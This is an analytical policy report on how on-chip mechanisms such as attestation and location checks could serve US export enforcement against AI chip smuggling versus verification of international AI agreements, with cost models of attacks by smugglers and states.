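# What export enforcement and treaty verification each require of on-chip mechanisms

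## AI chips, export controls and proposed AI agreements

An on-chip mechanism is a function in an AI chip, or in its firmware (the chip's built-in low-level software), that reports on the chip or limits what it does. Governments and researchers want such mechanisms for two purposes. The first is export enforcement, a state's work to keep controlled chips from places and users it has not approved. The United States restricts which countries may buy its most powerful AI chips, but smugglers evade the restriction, and chips that reported their location would help officials find smuggled ones. The second is treaty verification, which means checking that states keep an agreement on AI development or use. People who favour such agreements hope that chips could supply some of the evidence by showing how much computing a state did, on what and for whom. The proposed designs overlap a good deal, so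 an official who already has a mechanism for export enforcement may well ask whether it could also serve a treaty.

### AI chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. It has thousands of small arithmetic units that all do much the same thing, whereas the main processor of an ordinary computer has perhaps a few dozen powerful cores, each working through varied instructions. Most accelerators descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), and the industry still calls them GPUs. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including the H100, which analysts use as a yardstick for other chips, and the newer, faster B200.

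The demand for these chips comes from the size of the models. A large language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training means adjusting them over and over until the model predicts its training text well. A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and C is the total in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. Take a model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text. Training it needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 can manage roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual for training, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so one chip would need some 2,850 years. Sixteen thousand chips wired together would need a little over two months.

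Running the finished model (inference) takes far less arithmetic per word, around 2 × N operations. But the model's weights fill about 800 gigabytes and an H100 holds 80, so storing them takes ten chips. A popular service also has to answer many people at once, so it too occupies thousands of chips.

This dependence on hardware is the main reason regulators are interested in chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who do not speak for the United Nations, says that the computing used to train the leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and that large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Unlike an algorithm, which anyone can copy, a chip is in one place at a time. Chips also come in whole units of known speed, so an inspector can count them and add up their capacity. Few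 firms make them, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

### Export controls and smuggling

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before shipping certain goods to certain places or buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. It has controlled advanced AI chips since October 2022 and has widened the controls "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The controls are meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for advanced AI, military or civilian. Nvidia's most advanced chips cannot be sold to China at all. The best that Chinese buyers can get with a licence is the second-tier H200, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's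 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The controls also cover re-exports and transfers within a country after a chip's first sale. Since November 2026 they have applied to some foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

Once an exporter has handed over a server, though, BIS has few ways of knowing where it goes. Diversion means moving a chip from an approved buyer or place to an unapproved one. Typically, a front company in a third country buys servers as if for itself and passes them on to brokers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, collects press accounts of the trade. In some, sellers relabelled their shipments as tea or toys. Smugglers probably cleared about $140 million from three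 of the reported cases, while BIS's annual enforcement budget is about $55 million.

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the diversion of chips to China and elsewhere "indisputable" but says its exact volume is unknown. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, recalls that Nvidia's Jensen Huang insisted for years that there was no evidence of any smuggling, a position that is no longer tenable. Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so the published figures all come from statistical models, and how those models were built matters as much as the totals.

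The most quoted estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024. This is the median of a CNAS simulation, which extrapolated from known cases of shell companies re-exporting small lots and sham cloud providers buying in bulk. The plausible range was 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. At the median, smuggling would have supplied about 10 per cent of the training capacity that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

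A more recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), covers the whole period to the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing capacity of that many H100s, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China and 3 per cent of the world's. Epoch AI approached the number from both ends of the trade:

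- For diversion, it listed every publicly alleged case from 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, marked the allegations down for error, and then scaled up for cases that nobody had caught. This gave a median of about 530,000.
- For resale, it multiplied the likely number of sellers inside China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the likely sales of each (204 to 12,000 chips a year) and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. This gave about 700,000.

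The diversion figure's main weakness is its assumption about how much smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumed between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The figure's list of cases is also dominated by two, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which account for about nine-tenths of the listed capacity. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations.

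The published estimates roughly agree, but this is weak evidence that they are right because they share sources. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, well within Epoch AI's interval. But Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI also took the structure of its resale calculation from CNAS. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling of about $1.6 billion a year through Malaysia alone, though mismatched customs records can have innocent causes. Together, this evidence supports an estimate of "hundreds of thousands of chips"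 fairly well, but it is too weak to support a more exact number.

These totals leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS model, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Smuggling and remote access call for different remedies. A location check could expose a smuggled chip, but it would not flag a chip rented to a customer in China if the chip was in a Malaysian data centre, where its owner said it would be.

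### What an AI agreement might limit

At the start of December 2026, no international agreement in force capped the computing power states may use for AI or provided for inspecting AI chips. In September the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, agreed to a much looser arrangement called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Super intelligence is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two sides are to share methods of testing models and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The arrangement includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).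 After the two presidents met in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. His remarks, as AsiaOne carried them, mentioned no way of checking this stated limit on use, and it is hard to see how the location of a chip could help.

Proposals for firmer agreements differ in what they would restrict. The most discussed candidate is training compute. States might agree to ban training any model with more than, for example, 10²⁵ FLOP. Training the 400-billion-weight model described above would take more than three times that amount. An agreement could instead restrict facilities, by requiring each state to declare its large data centres and perhaps admit inspectors. Or it could restrict uses, for instance by allowing states to run existing models but not train new ones, or by keeping AI out of certain military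 roles. Some proposals add a duty to test models for dangerous abilities and to let other states confirm the results.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has analysed several of these options. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, and it wants an international halt, but its technical points do not depend on that view. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart treats training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It also notes that any limit on training is hard to verify because most chips that can run a model can also train one, so inspecting a state's chips cannot prove that the state is only serving users. Monitoring the largest data centres also gives a state that wants to cheat a reason to spread a training run over many small ones.

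### Signatures, attestation and signed firmware

Anyone receiving a report from a chip needs some assurance that it came from that chip. A public-key signature usually provides this. A computer generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may see. The holder of the private key can use it to compute a signature for any message, and anyone can check that signature with the public key. If the scheme is sound, nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes.

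Suppose that a server wants to confirm that it is in contact with a particular chip:

1. Before the sale, the manufacturer places a private key inside the chip, its attestation key, and files the matching public key under the chip's serial number.
2. The server picks a random number *n* that it has never used before and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip computes the signature *s* = Sign(private key, *n*) and sends it back.
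4. The server runs Verify(public key, *n*, *s*). If the check passes, whatever answered has access to that chip's key.

Without the random number, the server would always send the same message, and a smuggler could save one valid reply and replay it from a laptop for years.

An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it runs. To attest to its software, the chip signs *n* together with a hash of its firmware, a short value that changes if any of the code changes. The server then compares the hash with those of trusted versions. This works only if the code that computes the hash has not been tampered with, so the manufacturer also signs each firmware release. A small piece of permanent code in the chip checks this signature and stops any firmware that fails from starting. A counter in the chip prevents a return to older releases, which may have known flaws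 but still carry valid signatures.

This exchange establishes only which key replied, and a thief who extracted the key could reply from anywhere. The server can limit the possible locations by timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. CSET judges that such a system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads, would help BIS catch diverted chips and raise smugglers' costs, but it thinks the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

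A chip's reply to a location check would be less useful for verifying a treaty than for enforcing export controls. It would show a treaty partner that one chip is probably in a country that may never have denied having it. It would not show how many other chips are at the same site, whether they are training a prohibited model, or who is assigning their workloads. It also would not give a state a reason to trust a key installed by a rival state's manufacturer.

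## What each regime has to prove

Whether a mechanism is good enough depends on the claim it has to support. "The chip is where it should be" is too loose to test, because two officials could look at the same reading and disagree about whether the chip had passed. So before anyone chooses hardware, someone has to write the claim out as a full sentence. It needs five parts:

- a subject, which may be a chip, a data centre, a company or a state
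- a quantity that someone can measure, with a limit
- a tolerance, meaning how often the check may miss a violation or raise a false alarm
- a time span
- an audience, the party that the evidence has to convince

An export claim might be that the chip with a given serial number stayed within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore throughout 2027, with BIS accepting that the check will miss one diverted chip in five. A treaty claim might be that state A trained no model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027, with state B accepting a 5 per cent chance that a violation escaped notice. The figures are illustrative. The export claim is about one chip's location, while the treaty claim is about all the arithmetic done in a state.

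### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal for location checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It was still a bill at the start of December 2026, and its text has changed so much that anyone who cites it needs to name the version.

Cotton's original U.S. Senate bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require a location-verification mechanism in every controlled AI chip before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. Licence holders would also have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was not at the place named in the licence application, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it.

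The original bill also ordered the Commerce and Defense Departments to study further mechanisms within a year. They were to examine ways of preventing tampering, "workload verification methods", and ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips function. Commerce would then have two years to require whichever mechanisms it judged appropriate. The bill did not define workload verification, but the term ordinarily means checking what job a chip is doing, which is close to what a treaty would need.

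In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered a longer version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require the mechanism only to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", rather than to establish where the chip is. A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that the Commerce Secretary names. If a chip moved without permission from Malaysia to Indonesia, Cotton's bill would oblige the licence holder to report it, but under Huizenga's text the move would matter only if the Secretary had named Indonesia.

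The amendment also allows several kinds of evidence:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements by an American company, or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips (the amendment calls these attestations, but a company makes them, not a chip)
- ping-based location verification, in which a trusted landmark server at a known place times the chip's replies
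- any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip

The ping is the only method it names that requires the chip to do anything. The Secretary could also choose different methods for different regions and companies, so some exporters might comply with only a stock count. An official who has inherited an "export-grade mechanism" should first find out whether any of it is on the chip.

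Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits of stock need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound and applies equally to treaty inspections.

The reporting duty also changed. Rehman quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern. This reverses the burden in Cotton's bill, under which a licence holder reports only when it has credible information that something is wrong. Under the committee's version, companies would have to report a chip just because it stopped responding. A treaty would need a similar rule,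 since a state hiding chips would want them to stop responding. In Huizenga's text, though, the final regulations "may" include the reporting requirement, so the Secretary could leave it out.

The Act does not ban kill switches, functions that let someone disable a chip remotely, although commentators often say it does. Cotton's bill had no such ban, and its study would have covered ways of altering illicitly acquired chips. Huizenga's amendment contains a rule of construction under which the Act cannot be read as requiring kill switches, geofencing (limiting a chip to an approved area) or anything else that might hinder a chip's functions. The rule neither forbids these features nor limits the Commerce Department's other enforcement powers. Under the same clause, the Act cannot be read as requiring location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so a ping system under the Act would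 have to run on unmodified hardware.

Huizenga's version keeps the study, due within two years and updated annually for three more, but drops the phrase "workload verification methods". The Secretary could still examine such methods under a catch-all for preventing unauthorised use. Industry had reason to welcome the deletion. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology trade association ITI complained that a version of the bill raised the possibility of requiring workload verification at a time when foreign customers already had doubts about the security of American technology, which ITI considered unfounded.

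Two further provisions of the Act matter for a treaty. It would not apply to chips in the United States, and it would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty.

The Chip Security Act's route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, senators planned to include the chip act in a package of changes to the Senate's version, according to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two defence bills as they stood in mid-October, when the full House had passed its own but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services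 Committee. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add the Act to the defence bill, along with a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and new limits on chipmaking equipment. Enactment looked likely, but on 4 December the combined text was still to come, and both chambers would then have to pass it and the president would have to sign it.

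Faisal describes the Act's main duty as location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits Huizenga's list of methods better than Cotton's bill. The wording of the study and the kill-switch clause can't be relied on until the final text appears. If Huizenga's deadlines survive and the president signs in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027. Rehman calculates that improved mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment.

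### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement

On 30 November 2026, before Congress had acted, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose business is renting out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. This tool, which Nvidia introduced in 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites after shipment.

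In *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Stanciuc (2026) cites Bloomberg's view that Nvidia's announcement was a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came a day before Jensen Huang was due to face Congress. According to Faisal, Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing that week that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

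Neoclouds are a sensible choice, given the part that sham cloud providers play in the smuggling estimates. A front company posing as a neocloud would now have to show where its chips are or explain why it could not. But Fleet Intelligence supports only the claim that the chips a customer has enrolled are where the customer told Nvidia they would be. The requirement does not cover front companies posing as universities or manufacturers, neoclouds in the United States, or chips that Nvidia did not design. The tool gives BIS a list of chips in known hands, so investigators can concentrate on the rest.

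### The remote-access rule

Location checks cannot expose remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed remote access in an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while the agency collects comments and has been in force since 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which aims to stop companies from evading the limits on shipments by renting computing power in third countries.

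The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a new licence requirement for anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips. They need a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US arms-embargo list that includes China. The requirement also applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. BIS will decide applications case by case.

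"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. TPP, or total processing performance, is the US export-control measure of a chip's speed, weighted by the bit length of its arithmetic. The threshold equals about 760 H100s and applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese company 7 million TPP in Johor and another 7 million in Jakarta, each site is below the threshold, but the rule applies if the sites are linked, because their total is 14 million.

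The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre that bought its chips for local customers later starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already supplying such companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

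To comply, data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

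BIS therefore now needs to know how much computing power a foreign data centre supplies, to whom, and, in the case of recommender systems, for what purpose. Treaty negotiators would recognise these questions, but BIS expects companies to answer them through due diligence, by examining contracts, ownership records and customers' stated uses. Its explanation of the rule does not include measurement by the chips themselves, such as usage meters.

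Due diligence suits BIS because the duty depends on what the exporter knows. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an operator cannot simply avoid asking. But an operator deceived by a well-built front company may have broken no rule, even though the Chinese customer still gets its computing power. The threshold also measures speed, so a Chinese company that rents 11 million TPP stays below it whether it uses the chips for an afternoon or for three years, although it could do vastly more training in three years. Even with perfect compliance, BIS would have a list of who may use how many chips but no record of what the chips had computed.

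### The claims in a treaty

No AI treaty yet contains claims that a verifier could copy, but the proposed limits are easy enough to write as claims. Scher and Thiergart analysed several of these limits for MIRI.

- A cap on training: "Nobody in state A trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP." The subject is a training run, which can pause, restart or move between buildings, so the verifier has to add up the arithmetic wherever it took place.
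- A ban on new training: "State A's large data centres ran existing models and trained none." The permitted quantity is zero, and the verifier has to tell training from inference on chips that can do both.
- A duty to declare: "State A has listed every data centre above the agreed size." The quantity is the number of sites missing from the list.
- A duty to test: "State A tested this model for dangerous abilities and reported the results accurately." The subject is a model, so the verifier also has to establish that the tested model is the one in use.

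*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two subgoals of verification, confirming that declared uses are accurate and confirming that no large undeclared use exists. A verifier needs both, whatever the limit being checked. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips at five sites and says that they all serve users. Mechanisms on those chips could confirm the declaration while another 20,000 chips were training a forbidden model at a sixth site. A verifier who had searched the whole country and found no sixth site would still have to rule out training at the other five.

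On-chip mechanisms are much better suited to checking declared uses than to finding undeclared ones, because a chip has to be in contact with the verifier to report anything. They can help with undeclared use mainly through bookkeeping. If manufacturers' records show that 130,000 chips entered the country and the declared sites hold 100,000, the state has to explain the other 30,000. Some will have broken or been re-exported, but the verifier knows how many to ask about. As Rehman suggests, the optional record in the Chip Security Act could supply part of this data, but it would have no entries for chips in the United States and, in practice, few or none for those that Chinese companies make for use at home.

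The table compares the two regimes, taking the American measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Export enforcement | Treaty verification |
|---|---|---|
| Object | An exported chip; under the remote-access rule, also a foreign data centre and its customers | A state's whole stock of AI chips and the work they do |
| Quantity | Country or approximate location; for remote access, the TPP available to companies from listed countries | Total FLOP, type of workload, or number of undeclared sites |
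| Completeness | Partial coverage is useful | Must include every large group of chips in each state |
| Tolerance for misses | High, since each discovery still produces leads and raises smugglers' costs | Low, since the missed chips may be the violation |
| Consent | The buyer accepts checks in order to get chips | The host state agrees to the checks and may withdraw |
| Audience | BIS and American courts | Rival governments, perhaps through an international body |

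The difference in tolerance is larger than it may look. Epoch AI's central assumption was that about a quarter of chip diversion comes to light. A mechanism that raised this to a half would be a triumph for BIS, although half of the smuggled chips would still get through. For a treaty, the cap itself determines how many chips may go missing:

m = C / (r × t)

where C is the cap in FLOP, r is the useful speed of one chip, t is the time between full checks, and m is the number of hidden chips that could just reach the cap in that time. An H100 in practice manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. With a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and one full check a year (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds), m is about 800. If a state had 2 million such chips, the verifier would have to account for 99.96 per cent of them. An inventory that was 99 per cent complete would leave out 20,000 chips, and if the state wired these together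 they could reach the cap in about two weeks. Negotiators could ease the problem with a higher cap or more frequent checks, but they could not accept anything like the losses that BIS lives with.

False alarms also do more harm under a treaty. If a check wrongly flagged one chip in a thousand, a stock of 2 million would produce 2,000 false alerts each time the check ran. BIS could rank such alerts and send inspectors to the most suspicious sites. Under a treaty, each alert might become an accusation by one government against another, and a state that wanted to cheat could hide its violations among the false alarms.

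A designer can demand more under export controls than under a treaty, which states must agree to join. A company that wants American chips has to accept American conditions, and BIS can also put pressure on its government. The remote-access rule comes with a warning that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing. A state that joins a treaty has more room to bargain. It would want to know everything a mechanism transmits, and it would expect the other side to accept the same checks. The United States would then have to open its own data centres to a kind of scrutiny that the Chip Security Act would apply only abroad.

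## Who the mechanism must withstand: smugglers and states

Once officials have written out the claim, they need to ask who would want to falsify a chip's report and what that opponent could do. Security engineers record the answer in a threat model, a short description of the opponent. For an on-chip mechanism, it should cover the opponent's skill, money and time, its physical access to the chips, the number of chips it has to defeat, and its aim. The number and the aim matter as much as skill. For example, an attack that takes a week per chip and ruins one chip in three may suit a spy agency that wants a single secret, but it is no use to someone with 5,000 chips to sell.

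### Smugglers

Recent American prosecutions show in some detail how smugglers work. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker named Ting-Wei Sun. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the buyer, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

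The group allegedly deceived two sets of inspectors. Supermicro's own compliance team visited in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say these were dummies, non-working replicas of servers already in China. If each real server held eight GPUs, the usual number, about 16,900 GPUs were missing. That December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and the manager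 is still at large.

A Florida case was far smaller. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Janford Realtor, a front company that never took part in a property deal. Its owners and two associates allegedly sent 400 Nvidia A100s, an older model than the H100, to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, one of 50 H200s and one of ten supercomputers containing H100s. The group had received just over $3.89 million from China, which is less than $10,000 a chip even if all of it was for the 400 chips that arrived.

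Prosecutors do not describe an attack on a chip in either case. The accused did not need one, since a replica with the right sticker was apparently enough to pass a stock count. Attestation would have made that trick much harder, because a replica has no key to sign with. Smugglers would then have a reason to attack the chips themselves, so the use of a hair dryer is poor evidence of what they could do if they had to. Court records also cover only the smugglers whom investigators found, and the others may be more careful.

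Smugglers want working chips at a price that leaves a profit after they have paid front companies, shippers and anyone they have bribed. If defeating the mechanism costs more per chip than that profit, they will stop or switch to hardware without it. An export mechanism can therefore work without being unbreakable. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation in favour of the Chip Security Act, sets the standard at making evasion "more difficult, more expensive, and more likely to be detected".

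### A state that breaks an agreement

No court has described a state cheating on an AI treaty, so a threat model for states has to start from the powers and resources they are known to have. The host state can take over any building on its territory. It can order the data centre's operator to cooperate and the staff to keep quiet. It may have failure-analysis laboratories, where engineers open faulty chips to find out what went wrong, and the same instruments can read or alter a working chip. Some states also have foundries, the factories that make chips.

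A state can also spend years looking for one weakness, buying a few hundred chips and destroying them in tests. If the weakness is in a feature that every chip of the design shares, such as the permanent code that checks firmware signatures, the state can exploit it on all of them. The manufacturer cannot correct that code in chips it has already sold.

Smugglers and states also have different aims. A smuggler moves a chip and has to hide where it went. A state can leave its chips where it declared them and train a forbidden model there, as long as the chips' reports still look normal. It may accept a loss on every chip because it wants the model.

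| | Smuggling ring | Violating state |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Front companies, false paperwork and staged inspections; could hire hardware specialists | Chip laboratories and intelligence services, perhaps foundries |
| Money | Limited by the profit on each chip | Limited by what the forbidden model is worth to the state |
| Time | Weeks or months between purchase and resale | Years, possibly starting before the treaty does |
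| Physical access | Complete after delivery, but in secret | Complete and undisturbed between inspections |
| Number of chips | A handful to tens of thousands | From the few hundred needed to reach a low cap up to the whole national stock |
| Aim | A working chip in a forbidden place | Forbidden work on chips whose reports look normal |

The mechanism must withstand a wide range of smugglers because their shipments vary widely in size. Erich Grunewald says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a single shipment can contain anywhere from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

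### Three tiers of attacker

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, argues against treating "tamper-proof" as a property that a chip either has or lacks. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers and asks what each could realistically do.

**Commercial actors** want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. They mostly attack software, for instance by modifying weakly protected firmware or disguising one kind of workload as another. Signed firmware and a properly enforced start-up check can stop most of this, and chips like the H100 already have versions of both. But Nvidia built these features to protect cloud customers from one another, and they do not protect the GPU from physical attack.

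**Well-resourced non-state actors** work in places where the authorities leave them alone. They can buy equipment that infers a chip's secret key from tiny variations in its power use while it computes a signature. They can also briefly lower the supply voltage so that the chip skips a security check. Ansari expects these attackers to pick their targets rather than work on an industrial scale.

Nation states can strip off a chip's packaging, place microscopic needles on its internal wires, or cut and rejoin those wires with a focused ion beam. Ansari argues that such attacks "do not scale", since editing thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive even for a state. The greater danger is a compromised supply chain, where a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging spreads to an entire production run.

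The Supermicro group is hard to classify because it had the money of the middle tier, but its methods, as prosecutors describe them, required less technical skill than any of the three tiers has. A threat model should classify such a group by its money, because a ring with a billion-dollar turnover can hire people with the skills it lacks.

Ansari's claim about scale is correct for attacks that need laboratory work on every chip. It does not cover attacks that are hard to develop but easy to repeat on other chips, which are probably the more important case for a treaty.

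### Spreading the cost of an attack

The cost of an attack has a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of chips:

c = F / n + v

where F is the one-off cost of finding a break, n is the number of chips, v is the cost of applying the break to one chip, and c is the total cost per chip. Suppose that:

- finding a break costs $10 million in salaries, equipment and ruined chips
- applying it costs $1,000 per chip if the break is reusable, or $50,000 per chip if a laboratory has to open and edit each one
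- a smuggler makes $10,000 on each chip before paying for any attack

All of these figures are illustrative assumptions, but the chip counts are more realistic than the others. A shipment of 500 is close in size to the Florida case, and 16,900 is the estimate for the servers that Supermicro's auditors thought they had counted. The example uses 100,000 chips for the state, and developers of the most advanced models typically use more H100s than that, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

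| Chips | Cost per chip, reusable break | Cost per chip, laboratory work on each |
|---|---|---|
| 500, smuggled | $21,000 | $70,000 |
| 16,900, smuggled | about $1,600 | about $50,600 |
| 100,000, held by a state | $1,100 | $50,100 |

The small smuggler gives up in either case. With a reusable break, the attack costs the smuggler twice the profit on each chip, and the Florida group's receipts from China would not have covered the cost of finding the break. The state would pay $110 million in all, less than 4 per cent of the value of its chips at $30,000 each. The same mechanism, with the same flaw, would therefore be strong enough against the smuggler but nearly worthless against the state.

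The middle row is less favorable to export enforcement. With a reusable break, smuggling becomes profitable again at about 1,100 chips, and some smugglers may operate on that scale or larger. A ring of the size alleged in the Supermicro case would keep more than four-fifths of its profit.

If each chip needs laboratory work, altering 100,000 chips would cost about $5 billion, more than the chips are worth, which supports Ansari's point. But a state may not need that many. Under the illustrative cap of 10²⁵ FLOP with one full check a year, about 800 unmonitored H100s could reach the cap between checks. Editing 800 chips would cost about $50 million, including the search for the break. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would require 8,000 chips and about $410 million, which a large state could still afford. Whether an attack scales far enough therefore depends partly on the cap that negotiators choose.

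### Smugglers with a state behind them

A defender of export-grade mechanisms might reply that this contrast is overstated, because a government can back a smuggling network. There is some evidence for this. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged the owner of a Californian technology company with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China. In the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official says the man allegedly sold them to the Chinese government. Uko (2026) reports in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* that the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork.

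The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes another case, in which a Houston businessman and his firm admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand, "SANDKYAN". Prosecutors also charged others, including the head of the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company.

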